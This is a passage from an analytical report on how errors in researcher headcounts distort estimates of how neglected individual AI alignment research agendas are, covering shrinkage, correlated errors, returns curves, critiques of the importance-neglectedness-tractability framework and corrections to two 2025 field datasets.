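If every count is equally unreliable, shrinkage brings the estimates closer together without changing their order. The order can change when some counts are more reliable than others. Suppose a compiler guesses that one agenda has a single researcher, with σ = 1.2, and is fairly sure that another has two, with σ = 0.2. Shrinkage moves the guess from 1 to 3.9 and the firmer count only from 2 to 2.1, so the second agenda now looks more neglected (own calculation, same typical size and τ). Karnofsky wanted this kind of result, as he objected to rankings that give no credit for well-grounded estimates.

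It is hard to decide where the typical size and τ should come from. BeerAdvocate could calculate its average from millions of reviews, but the strength of its adjustment was still a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list when the site weakened its adjustment. He also asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average for deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. A new approach to interpretability could likewise be grouped with alignment agendas, interpretability projects or start-up research topics, and a typical start-up research topic may well have two people rather than 15.

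One source is the list of counts itself. Lewis (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, suggested using the variance among a set of estimates to judge how far each should regress towards the mean. If errors are independent of true sizes, the variance of the recorded ln N is τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² leaves τ². The illustrative values imply that 90% of recorded counts should fall between about 1.5 and 147 (own calculation), which is compatible with the recorded range of one to about 200. But the list can't be used to correct an error that affects all of its entries, and its average omits agendas that nobody noticed.

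The compiler could also count a few randomly chosen agendas carefully, by asking the researchers, and use those as the reference group. Comparing the careful counts with the rough ones would also give an estimate of σ. 80,000 Hours' $1 million floor is a cruder prior, which moves every small agenda to the same value.

The result is moderately sensitive to these choices. A recorded count of one becomes 1.5 if the typical size is 5 people instead of 15, and 2.7 if it is 50. Changing τ matters more. The count becomes 3.9 at τ = 0.7 and only 1.3 at τ = 2 (own calculation). A commenter under *How much do you believe your results?*, a post about a similar adjustment, argues that large corrections require the true spread to be about as small as the noise, which will almost never be the case when a few options are vastly better than the rest. Agenda headcounts are an intermediate case because they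 differ by more than a typical counting error, but not by so much that the errors stop mattering.

### Errors that agendas share

Many errors in headcounts are connected across agendas, which a simulation misses if it draws each agenda's headcount separately. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought that its list probably lacks dozens of organisations that do at least some work on AI safety. If such gaps affect all agendas in proportion, so that every true headcount is, say, 1.5 times the recorded one, every marginal value is a third lower than it looked. That matters to a funder comparing alignment with pandemic prevention, but not to one choosing between alignment agendas, because the agendas' order and the ratios between them stay the same.

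Requiring the errors to be in proportion is a strong condition. If the compiler instead missed the same number of people from each agenda, the ranking can change. Suppose the compiler recorded one researcher on agenda A and two on agenda B, but B is 1.5 times as solvable. The recorded counts give A a marginal value of 1 and B a marginal value of 0.75. If the compiler missed three people on each, the values are 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B (own calculation, assuming marginal value proportional to 1/N).

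A simulation can include a shared error by drawing one multiplier per run, applying it to every agenda, and then applying a separate error to each. If two agendas each have σ = 0.7 and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of their headcounts extends a factor of 5.1 in either direction. If half of the error variance is shared, the factor falls to 3.2, and if all of it is shared, the ratio is exact (own calculation). Treating shared errors as independent therefore makes agendas look harder to compare than they are.

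A classification error changes two counts in opposite directions. Suppose two agendas have three researchers each, and the compiler puts one person under the wrong heading. The list then shows two and four. Neglectedness, measured as one divided by the number of researchers, rises from 0.33 to 0.50 for one agenda and falls to 0.25 for the other, so the first looks twice as neglected as the second. If the compiler had only missed one person, it would have looked 1.5 times as neglected.

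Drawing the two totals separately misses this pattern. A better method is to randomly assign each researcher whose agenda is uncertain. Suppose each agenda has two certain members, and one more researcher is equally likely to belong to either. In every run, one agenda has three people and the other has two. If the program instead drew the totals independently, it would count that researcher twice in a quarter of runs and leave them out in another quarter, so half of all runs would end in a tie that can't happen (own calculation).

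Errors in different factors can also be correlated. St Jules shows that multiplying the averages of two factors understates the average of their product if the factors tend to be high together, and overstates it if one tends to be high when the other is low. An estimator who works out solvability from the same headcount will overstate it, because an undercount raises one factor and lowers the other. For two lognormal factors, each with σ = 0.7 and a correlation of −0.5 between their logs, assuming independence would overstate the average of their product by 28% (own calculation). St Jules suggests starting with independent distributions, checking how much a dependence could change the result, and modelling it only if it could change the estimator's priorities.

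### Are lognormal inputs arbitrary?

Critics of these simulations object that people choose lognormals out of habit. The software encourages this. Squiggle's "to" notation produces lognormals because, according to its documentation, they are commonly used in practice, which does not show whether they fit. A commenter on St Jules's essay worried more generally that so much mathematics gives "a sheen of precision" to a rough communication device.

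The choice has some justification for headcounts. A count depends on the share of people the compiler found, the share filed correctly and the fraction of the week each person gives to the work. These factors multiply together, and the product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. With only about three factors, this supports using a log scale but doesn't prove that the distribution has a particular shape.

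The exact shape of the distribution also matters little once the estimator has chosen a log scale. The average of 1/N is between 0.39 and 0.41 for the lognormal and log-uniform distributions in the table, compared with 0.26 for the uniform distribution. Anyone who doubts a lognormal input can rerun the calculation with another shape to see whether the conclusion changes.

The objection applies more strongly to the interval. If the true 90% range for the agenda is 0.5 to 20 people instead of 1 to 10, the median stays at 3.16 but the average of 1/N rises from 0.40 to 0.59 (own calculation). An estimator who chose too narrow a range could not discover the mistake from the simulation.

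A standard distribution may also discard information the compiler has. Suppose the compiler has confirmed three full-time researchers and thinks that any number from zero to seven more is equally likely to be missing. N then runs from 3 to 10, so no draw can come near zero, and the average of 1/N is 0.18, only 16% more than 1 divided by the average N (own calculation). Identifying a few researchers by name does more to limit the average of 1/N than any refinement of the distribution's shape.

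### GiveWell's more cautious practice

GiveWell has more experience than most organisations with models of this kind, and it uses simulation sparingly. It still ranks programmes by its best-guess estimates. In its 2023 plan, it said it would routinely add 25th and 75th percentiles for the main inputs, and would run simple Monte Carlo simulations in some cases, such as for its top charities. It did not expect this to change its grants much. Before the criticism that led to the plan, it had doubted that distributions would provide enough useful information to justify the time and complexity.

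GiveWell's example is a campaign to distribute insecticide-treated bed nets in Uganda. Its best guess is that the campaign does 18 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th of 27. That range covers only the middle half of the probability. If the distribution were lognormal, the 90% interval would run from about 2.7 to 71, a 27-fold range (own calculation). GiveWell sets the percentiles on its inputs by judgement because published confidence intervals leave out doubts about whether a study was well designed.

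The critic Noah Haber wanted GiveWell to go further by giving every input a probability distribution, running a simulation and choosing programmes by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile. This was meant to avoid favouring programmes with the noisiest evidence. GiveWell replied that the method would penalise uncertainty twice, because it already adjusts its inputs sceptically. For example, GiveWell applies an 87% discount to a trial's finding that deworming children raises their adult incomes.

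The double penalty can be large. For the agenda with 1 to 10 people, shrinkage towards a typical size of 15, with τ = 1.2, reduces the median neglectedness from 0.32 to 0.21, and taking the 20th percentile of the shrunken distribution reduces the estimate further to 0.13 (own calculation). If GiveWell made one overall adjustment, it would prefer to remove its other adjustments first and pull the final estimate towards a prior for that type of programme. But it finds it easier to judge whether a single input is plausible than whether a final estimate is. For agendas, adjusting an input would mean correcting the headcount rather than the marginal value calculated from it.

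Two of GiveWell's mistakes resemble the problem with small agendas. To account for insecticide resistance, its model reduced the effect of bed nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell now thinks this difference is mostly noise, because resistance test results range from 0% to 100% within many countries. It considered pulling each country's estimate towards the regional average. GiveWell's figures also implied that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi in Nigeria, although a trial in India had found that rotavirus vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. GiveWell blames slicing data by age, region and disease, which makes it easy to pick options that look good only by chance. Dividing a few hundred researchers among dozens of agendas carries the same risk.

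GiveWell concedes that it can't prove its method gets closer to the truth than Haber's, because it never observes the true values. It also points out that, under either method, a simulation covers only the uncertainty in the inputs somebody chose to model and can't show whether those inputs were the right ones. For this reason GiveWell also considers expert opinion and an organisation's track record. If the value of another researcher depends mainly on something other than 1/N, an accurate distribution of N won't reveal that.

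## The view that headcounts should not be divided by at all

Three writers on the Effective Altruism Forum object to using neglectedness as a separate factor, but they differ on what to do with the headcount. *Against neglectedness* calls the factor useless as 80,000 Hours defines it and proposes modeling diminishing returns separately. John Halstead, whose critique prompted the forum post *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, would estimate marginal value directly wherever possible and use neglectedness only where it isn't. In *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, Michael Wiebe uses the amount of effort to find how far along its returns curve a problem already is, rather than dividing by it.

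All three wrote about world problems such as poverty and climate change, but their arguments also apply to alignment agendas, where N is harder to get right.

### The cancellation argument

The three ratios in the 80,000 Hours framework multiply to the good done per extra person because everything else cancels. Cotton-Barratt called this trivial, but Sacha thinks it is fatal. If the intermediate quantities cancel, any other quantity would do as well, such as the number of dragons in Westeros, the fictional setting of *Game of Thrones*:

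good done / extra person = (good done / dragons in Westeros) × (dragons in Westeros / extra person)

This holds for any number of dragons above zero, so counting the dragons can't help anyone work out what a researcher is worth. Sacha argues that the percentage increase in effort is no more relevant than the number of dragons.

Suppose an estimator judges that one more person would solve 2% of an agenda's problem. If the estimator thinks the headcount, N, is 3, one more person is a 33% increase in effort, so solvability is 6% of the problem per 100% increase. Multiplying by 1/3 gives back the 2%. If the estimator thinks N is 6, solvability is 12%, and multiplying by 1/6 gives 2% again (own calculation). The headcount cancels out, so its accuracy doesn't affect the result in this case.

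An error in the headcount distorts the estimate when the estimator takes solvability from a rule of thumb, because nothing then offsets the error. An estimator who already knows the marginal value should therefore report it directly, because calculating it from the headcount can only leave it unchanged or make it less accurate.

A commenter under the essay replied that the good done per extra person is hard to judge as a whole, and that the separate factors are easier to measure and compare. But if headcount and solvability each have a tenfold range, their product has a 26-fold interval, so a direct estimate is better if its interval is narrower than that.

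A headcount can still be useful when combined with a poor direct estimate. If the direct estimate has a hundredfold interval and the count-based one a 26-fold interval, their best weighted average has a 14-fold interval (own calculation, assuming lognormal and independent errors). In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same person usually makes both estimates and brings the same misconceptions to each. If the direct estimate already includes all the information in the headcount, including the headcount again adds only error.

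### What the critics would do instead

Sacha accepts that returns often diminish and that neglectedness roughly tracks the value of entering a field when all else is equal. But Sacha objects that all else is seldom equal, so even a brief look at what a field needs is better evidence. One reason, the essay argues, is that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. It concludes that we should assess pairs of causes and people instead of causes alone. 80,000 Hours agrees that people differ greatly, writing that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and it scores personal fit separately. In an agenda of three people, one such person could be doing nearly all the work, and the FTE count would not show it.

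Another problem comes up in the discussion under the essay. If well-informed researchers join whichever agenda they can add the most value to, they will keep moving until one more person would add the same value to any agenda. Under logarithmic returns, an agenda with ten times as many people must then have ten times the k, the constant for how tractable its problem is. An estimator who divides by N and uses the same k for both would rate the smaller agenda ten times higher, even though one more person would add the same value to either (own calculation).

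80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the area for bad reasons, and thinks they often do. One participant in the discussion defended neglectedness by arguing that people choose less rationally between causes than within one. That defence is weaker for alignment agendas, because researchers choose between them within a single cause and often know the alternatives well.

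Halstead still counts neglectedness among the many things that affect how much of a problem an extra dollar solves, along with political opposition and the difficulty of coordination. He would use the ratio of a problem's importance to the effort it receives for a first ranking when nobody can estimate marginal value directly. For high-stakes choices he wants the direct estimate, which saves the time spent measuring the whole problem and doesn't assume diminishing returns.

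One of his examples comes from the economist Lant Pritchett. If the world has 40,000 economists who each cost $150,000 a year, the profession costs $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. Suppose their only effect was to raise the probability of China's turn to growth-friendly policies by four percentage points. The extra output from that turn was worth about $14 trillion, so the expected gain is $560 billion, or $1.87 per dollar spent (own calculation). The anti-poverty programme Pritchett compares it with returns $1.72 per dollar.

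This argument doesn't require an estimate of how neglected economics is, but it does use a headcount to calculate the cost. If there were actually 80,000 economists, the estimated return would halve. That return is also an average over the whole profession, whereas someone deciding whether to become an economist needs the return on one more economist, which is lower if returns diminish.

Wiebe considers it artificial to have a term for the percentage increase in resources, because what matters is the effect of each dollar. He defines tractability as the share of the problem solved per dollar and treats it as a curve that usually falls as spending rises. "Crowdedness", the amount already being spent, determines where to read the curve. For alignment agendas, this means drawing a curve for each one and reading it at the current headcount. The more crowded of two agendas has the lower marginal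 value if they have the same curve, but if their curves differ, crowdedness alone isn't enough to tell which is better.

Wiebe goes further and claims that low crowdedness can never make up for low tractability. That doesn't follow from his own method. Suppose two equally important agendas have logarithmic returns and the second is twice as tractable at every size. If the first has three researchers and the second has 30, their marginal values are proportional to 1/3 and 2/30, so the less tractable agenda has five times the marginal value (own calculation). A counting error can therefore still reverse a comparison that uses Wiebe's method.

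### Judging a doubling of the people on the list

80,000 Hours answers the charge that its counts are too low by arguing that the effort they leave out is reflected in lower solvability. For example, few research institutes try to prevent ageing, but most progress on it probably comes from general biomedical research. Extra direct effort will then solve less of the problem, because other people have already tried many of the promising approaches.

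This answer works only if solvability is defined relative to the counted effort. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) describes the switch from scoring solvability qualitatively to measuring it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. The size of a doubling depends on the count, so a counting error affects the newer measure but not the qualitative score.

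If an agenda has three listed researchers but six people actually working on it, and returns are logarithmic, a naive estimator divides the standard value of a doubling, k ln 2, by three, although a real doubling would take six newcomers. A consistent estimator uses the value of doubling only the listed count. Those three newcomers would raise the real total from six to nine, adding k ln(9/6), which the estimator then divides by three.

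| Estimate | Calculation | Value per person | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | k ln 2 / 3 | 0.231k | 100% too high |
| Consistent | k ln(9/6) / 3 | 0.135k | 17% too high |
| True average over a doubling | k ln 2 / 6 | 0.116k | none |

These figures are this report's own calculations. The remaining 17% comes from averaging over three newcomers instead of six, since earlier newcomers achieve more. The next person would add k ln(7/6), or 0.154k, so for someone deciding whether to join, the naive figure is 50% too high and the consistent figure is 12% too low.

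A commenter under *Against neglectedness* noticed the same effect in a hypothetical village where everyone has received $2,000 and is about to get $1,000 more. Under the framework, the transfer is worth 2.5 units of wellbeing per person, but the true gain is 3, because the first half of a doubling does more good than the second.

The offset also works for much worse undercounts. If the list includes one person in ten, the naive estimate is ten times the true average over a doubling, while the consistent one is 38% too high. That error can't exceed 44%, however many people are missing (own calculation).

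The estimator gets this benefit only by correctly judging what three more people would add to the work of six while believing that there are only three. This could happen if the missing people publish, since the estimator could then know their results without knowing their number. It is much less likely if they work inside a company that publishes little. The estimator would then expect newcomers to solve easy problems that somebody has already solved, value a doubling at k ln 2, and arrive at 0.231k again.

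An estimator who does judge it correctly hardly needs the count. Asking about two newcomers instead of three gives k ln(8/6)/2, or 0.144k each (own calculation), which is an equally good answer. The three is now the size of an imaginary team, so it doesn't need to match the real headcount. The 80,000 Hours reply therefore reduces the error by turning the calculation into a direct estimate.

### How the returns curve sets the damage

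If no direct estimate is available, the harm from a wrong count depends on how fast returns diminish. Sacha proposes that one more unit of effort, added to the R units already spent, contributes

(R + 1)^D − R^D

where D describes the returns of the particular project. If D is 1, everyone contributes the same. If D is 0.5, the fourth person on an agenda contributes about three times as much as the 31st, whereas 1/N implies ten times as much (own calculation, treating R as the number of people).

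Except at the smallest sizes, this contribution is roughly proportional to N^−η, where η = 1 − D. Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1. If the true headcount is r times the recorded one, the estimated marginal value is r^η times the true one. The table gives this factor for several curves (own calculation).

| η | Shape of returns | Half the people missed | Two thirds missed | Nine tenths missed |
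|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Progress approaches a ceiling | 2.8 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Progress grows with the square root of N | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 0 | Every researcher adds the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | Each researcher adds more than the last | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A tenfold error in the count produces a tenfold error in the estimate at η = 1, about a threefold error at η = 0.5, and no error at η = 0. In the last row, the undercount makes the agenda look worse than it is.

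A low η reduces the influence of headcount relative to scale and solvability, but it doesn't make a ranking by headcount any more reliable, because it shrinks the real differences between agendas by the same exponent as the errors. Under logarithmic returns, an additional researcher is worth 33 times as much in an agenda with three people as in an equally important and solvable one with 100, compared with only 5.8 times as much at η = 0.5 (own calculation). Choosing the wrong one of these two curves changes the comparison nearly sixfold, a larger error than missing half the people would cause.

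Sacha suggests estimating D from a project's history, by comparing progress with resources at several points, but admits that this is difficult. A three-person agenda that began last year has almost no history to use. Sacha also offers a rough guide that returns should diminish more slowly when a full solution requires more work, because there are more easy sub-problems. By that argument, returns should diminish slowly in a small agenda with an enormous problem, and a miscount would change the estimate less than 1/N suggests.

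*Against neglectedness* also describes "clustered value" problems, which yield almost nothing until they are fully solved. Its examples include vaccines and cold fusion, as well as AI safety if any remaining flaw in the design could be disastrous. If a breakthrough takes a fixed number of working hours, every hour is worth the same whether it comes early or late, and η is effectively zero. Few alignment agendas fit this description completely, since partial results in interpretability, for example, can be useful on their own.

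### Very small groups

If the second person on an agenda achieves more than the first, the value of joining rises with N at the start, whereas dividing by N makes it fall. The set-up costs described in *A cause can be too neglected* could have this effect. Returns would then follow an S-shaped curve that is shallow at first, steep in the middle and shallow again as the problem nears a solution.

Suppose N researchers solve a share N²/(N² + 25) of a problem, a curve invented for illustration. Five people would then solve half of it, and ten would solve 80%. The table shows how much one more person would add, as calculated for this report.

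| People already at work | Share of the problem the next person solves | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | undefined |
| 1 | 9.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 7.2% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.10 |

If the list shows one person and there are really three, correcting the count reduces 1/N by two thirds but raises the value of joining by 26% on this curve. Above about three people, both measures fall as the count rises.

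A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* proposed measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for one extra person or dollar. On the invented curve, a lone researcher who starts an empty agenda solves 3.8% of the problem, while a team of three solves 8.8% per person (own calculation). A funder who can hire all three should therefore value the agenda differently from a researcher who can offer only one career. Another commenter warned that an S-shaped curve can stay almost flat until investment is extremely large, in which case even the team would achieve little.

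80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns the norm and doubts that very small problem areas are an exception. It writes that these areas might have increasing returns, but that the first people to enter an area also find out whether it is promising, which is valuable even if they solve nothing. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than within problem areas. In alignment, however, a single small organisation is sometimes the whole of an agenda, so increasing returns may apply to the agenda too.

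How much set-up a new agenda needs also depends on what it can borrow. A commenter on the essay guessed that campaigners for baitfish could reuse the skills of other animal-welfare groups. The essay's author replied that corporate campaigns need well-known companies whose customers care about animals, which the baitfish trade lacks. An alignment agenda may likewise skip much of the shallow part of the curve if it can take tools and trained staff from a larger one, but it may be unable to do so if it starts with unfamiliar mathematics.

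*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) argues that the formal framework can handle any of these curves. It replaces the three ratios with derivatives (rates of change at a point) and multiplies them using the chain rule of calculus, which doesn't require returns to diminish. This is correct, but the estimator then has to work out solvability afresh at each headcount instead of assuming a fixed percentage per doubling. The draft also warns that judging a cause only by its next dollar resembles a greedy algorithm, a procedure that always takes the best immediate step. A funder who followed such a procedure would never pay an agenda's set-up costs, even if the later returns were excellent.

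### Work that is the same but doesn't count

The AI researcher David Krueger objected on LessWrong that the 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 people discounts work that is technically indistinguishable from the work it counts. His main concern was the effect of publicising such numbers. He thought stressing neglectedness could encourage an us-versus-them attitude and give AI researchers who were beginning to worry about the risks the impression that they didn't count.

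The objection is also a problem for dividing by headcount. Suppose three people work on an agenda because they are worried about AI, and 27 academics do the same technical work for other reasons. N is 3 if we count only the people with that motive and 30 if we count everyone doing the work. If returns are logarithmic and depend on the work, the naive estimate is 0.231k per person, ten times the true average of 0.023k over a doubling (own calculation). A more careful search for people with the right motives would not reduce this error.

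Judging solvability for a doubling of the three would again remove most of the error, if the estimator knows the academic literature. 80,000 Hours also allows weighting each person's effort by how well it is directed at the problem, as long as the same weights apply to solvability. Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* discounts academics in this way. But if the weight on each of the 27 academics could be anything from 0.1 to 1, the weighted count could be anywhere from 5.7 to 30 people (own calculation), and listing names would not narrow that range.

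Krueger wanted the field to work out which kinds of work make a particular difference to existential safety, and to build wider agreement about the answer. Anyone estimating neglectedness would need the same knowledge to weight the headcount or do without it.

### What a direct estimate needs

To value one more researcher directly, an estimator has to estimate what that person would work on, how likely the work is to succeed, how soon somebody else would have done it anyway, and how much the result would matter. That value has to be in a unit that also fits the other agendas. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in back-of-the-envelope estimates, suggests trying this for a promising project when it is very unclear what share of a problem present-day work can affect.

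Funders can use both methods. Oehlsen (2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried to equalise the marginal returns of its spending on global health and wellbeing while also using importance, neglectedness and tractability.

Direct estimates are easiest where past results are a good guide, as in global health, where trials show what a bed net or a vaccine achieves. 80,000 Hours says the method is extremely hard to use in some areas, including original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Each uncertain factor also widens the range of the estimate. If the chance of success, the value of the result and the share that others would have done anyway each have a 90% interval spanning a factor of 10, the interval for their product spans a factor of 54 (own calculation, assuming independent lognormal errors). With only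 two such factors, headcount and solvability, the interval spans a factor of 26.

Estimating output per person from an agenda's track record still requires a headcount, because the estimator has to divide the value of last year's output by the number of people who produced it. If six people wrote four useful papers but the list shows only three people, output per person comes out at 1.33 papers instead of 0.67, the same twofold error as before. The result is also an average, while the decision depends on what one more person would add.

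This problem can be avoided by asking the agenda's leaders what their most recent recruit got done that would not have happened otherwise. But an agenda with three people may have had only one recent recruit, and that person's output will reflect their own ability and luck as well as how much room the agenda has for more people.

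## How far off the counts of single agendas are

How wrong a headcount is likely to be partly determines whether to accept it, put a range around it or do without it. Nobody seems to have audited a headcount of alignment agendas, but two datasets from 2025 cover much of the same research, and people who know some of the listed groups have corrected individual entries. Counts for a single organisation often seem to be off by about a factor of two, and the two datasets sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more on a single agenda.

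### How the two datasets were made

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives each of about 70 technical organisations one FTE figure and one category. McAleese told a reader that the figures came from looking at team pages, LinkedIn, and each organisation's outputs and associated people, then making "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, McAleese read the published research agendas and papers and tried to count the teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. This leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time, and McAleese accepted that there could be many.

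The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, started from research outputs instead of organisations. Arb gathered more than 3,000 links, filtered and sorted them with a language model, and then reviewed the results by hand. The published review includes about 800 links across roughly 70 agendas. Arb asked 50 researchers to check the entries in their own areas, though it says the coverage was imperfect. In its notes on methods, Arb explains how it assigned papers to agendas but not how it arrived at the FTE figures, which are probably guesses too. The entries for the large AI companies have no FTE figures.

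McAleese's list gives each organisation one category, so nobody is counted twice, but an agenda's count leaves out anyone who pursues it at an organisation filed under another. Arb Research lets people appear under several agendas, which describes how researchers work more accurately, but the entries no longer add up to a meaningful total. Even the low ends of its ranges add up to about 1,140 FTEs, nearly twice the 604 that McAleese counts as active in 2025 (own calculation).

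The datasets also differ in what they count as part of the field. Arb Research puts "iterative alignment", the work of adjusting a model's outputs during and after training, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", because the post-training teams at most AI companies do it. That is almost as many as McAleese's total for the whole technical field.

No count from 2026 seems to break the field down by agenda. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. The age of the 2025 data matters less than its other faults, because Arb Research thinks the field grows by around 20% a year, so a correct total from a year ago would now be about 17% too low (own calculation). But single agendas can grow much faster. Emergent misalignment, the study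 of how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave generally, was a new agenda in the 2025 review and already had an estimated 10 to 50 FTEs.

### Errors that readers found

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* originally listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether these were its core team and its hackathon volunteers, McAleese replied that the duplication was a mistake. The corrected version has a single row with 30 FTEs.

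The correction lowered the stated total by 16, from 645 to 629, although replacing 50 FTEs with 30 should have lowered it by 20. The difference arises because the rows of the first table add up to 649, so its printed total was 4 too low (own calculation).

Readers questioned other entries too. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had "40+ people now", while the list gave 30. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, called the list's figure of 10 a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs. The table also includes the staff member's correction to the Leverhulme Centre's entry in the governance list.

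| Organisation | FTEs listed | Corrected figure | Corrected ÷ listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | 50 (two rows) | 30 | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 40 or more | 1.3 or more |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | about 6 | 0.25 |

These four corrections typically change a count by a factor of 2.2 (own calculation, using the root mean square of the log ratios and treating "40 or more" as 40). This corresponds to a σ of about 0.8, slightly more than the 0.7 implied by a 90% interval of 1 to 10. The Leverhulme Centre's correction contributes most to the factor, which falls to 1.6 without it.

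The four corrections are a small, non-random sample. Readers are more likely to write in about an entry that looks badly wrong, which makes the typical error seem larger than it is. The corrections are also partly guesses. But some raise the count and others lower it, so multiplying every entry by the same factor would not fix the list.

Adding up the categories in the table produces a large error that outsiders can spot, because the table includes three organisations it marks as closed in 2024, with 25 FTEs between them. McAleese leaves them out of the 604 active FTEs. The rows for agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as agency mathematically, add up to 18 FTEs. Ten of those belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical work McAleese marks as ended. Removing them leaves 8, which makes the agenda look 2.25 times as neglected (own calculation).

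### A suspected undercount of 50 to 100%

One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* tried to estimate how many people the whole list misses. McAleese's figures for past years were all higher than in the 2022 analysis. For 2016, the earlier analysis implied fewer than 50 technical researchers and the later one more than 100. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If the same is true of today's count, the reader estimated, the real number of active FTEs is probably 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

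McAleese agreed that the new list includes more organisations, but gave another reason for the revision. The 2022 analysis assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. The 2025 analysis assumes that each has always been its current size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind for every year since its founding in 2010. Another reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015. McAleese conceded that the new estimate for that year, about 50, was too high because of the constant-size assumption.

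The change of assumption is enough to explain the revision for 2016, even if no missing researchers were discovered. The corrected 2025 list gives 108 FTEs for that year if organisations never change size, but about 33 (own calculation) if each grew by the same number of FTEs every year, from one at its founding to its listed size in 2025.

The two analyses are much closer for 2022. The new list implies 386 FTEs, 29% more than the 300 McAleese estimated at the time (own calculation), and some of that gap must also come from treating young organisations as fully grown. The pattern of revisions is therefore weak evidence that today's count is 50 to 100% too low.

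The count may still be that low for other reasons. In 2026, the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML accepted 999 papers that a language model classified as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. Of the 954 with searchable full texts, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of the other papers' authors are probably academics who work on safety part of the time, and a list of safety organisations will miss most of them. Their total in FTEs depends on how much of their work counts, which is also why Leech's estimates were so wide.

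The academics missing from the counts are unlikely to be spread evenly across agendas. Since 2019, those two conferences and NeurIPS have accepted 657 safety papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. A 50% correction to every agenda's count would probably be too small for interpretability and too large for agendas that few academics work on.

### What the ranges in the Shallow review cover

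Arb Research usually gives a range instead of a single number, which better reflects how little anyone knows. The table groups Arb's 74 agendas by type of entry, leaving out the company entries (own tally).

| FTE entry | Agendas | Top ÷ bottom | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 | Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) |
| 2 to 20 or 5 to 50 | 3 | 10 | AI control (getting useful work safely out of AI systems that may be hostile) |
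| 10 to 100 | 3 | 10 | Chain-of-thought monitoring; guaranteed-safe AI (proving that outputs meet a specification) |
| 1 to 5, 10 to 50 or 20 to 100 | 13 | 5 | Brain-like AGI safety; emergent misalignment |
| Narrower ranges | 25 | 1.5 to 4 | Reverse engineering of models (100 to 200) |
| 100+ | 3 | no upper end | Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) |
| Single number | 6 | 1 | Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents), with 3 |
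| Blank | 11 | none | Agent foundations; debate (AI systems arguing before a human judge) |

For the 54 agendas with both a lower and an upper figure, the upper figure is a median of five times the lower. The widest ranges mostly start and end on round numbers, which suggests that they are rough size classes rather than counts of people, so "1 to 10" may mean little more than "small".

The ten agendas with that entry probably differ a good deal in size. For natural abstractions, the review names five people and lists ten outputs. For tiling agents, which studies how an AI system could modify itself without becoming unaligned, it names one person and lists four outputs. The lists of names are incomplete, but they suggest that the first agenda is larger, even though both are given the same range.

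Readers can easily mistake a blank entry for zero. The entry for agent foundations is blank, but the review lists ten outputs for it and McAleese lists several organisations working on it. The entry for debate is also blank, but its listed researchers include people at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The people running an agenda can often replace a wide range with a single figure. The 2024 edition of the review gave 1 to 10 FTEs for the agent-foundations group led by Alex Altair, now called Dovetail Research. Altair commented that the figure was 2, averaged over the year, and added a fifth name to the four in the entry. Counting names would have given 5, two and a half times Altair's figure. McAleese's 2025 list gives Dovetail 5 FTEs. The group may have grown by then, but counting its members would also give 5.

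A count can also miss a very small agenda entirely. The 2024 edition at first left out Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI safety, which the 2023 edition had covered, and his work was restored after a comment. McAleese lists only Byrnes on that agenda, so the oversight removed everyone on it.

Counting people under several agendas can inflate small counts. Arb Research lists John Wentworth and David Lorell under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory, which tries to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Sam Eisenstat appears under natural abstractions and agent foundations. If these three split their time evenly between their two agendas, the five people listed under natural abstractions make 3.5 FTEs, and its neglectedness rises from 0.20 to 0.29 (own calculation, treating the five as the whole agenda and the other two as full time). The review's data also contain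 two spellings of Lorell's surname, so a program that removes duplicates by matching exact names would count him as two people.

Some entries contain plainer mistakes. AE Studio, a company with an estimated 15 FTEs on overlooked alignment ideas, complained that the three outputs listed for it had the right links but invented titles. It suspected that a language model had written the titles and that nobody had noticed. The mistake does not affect the FTE figure, but it suggests that some entries were barely checked.

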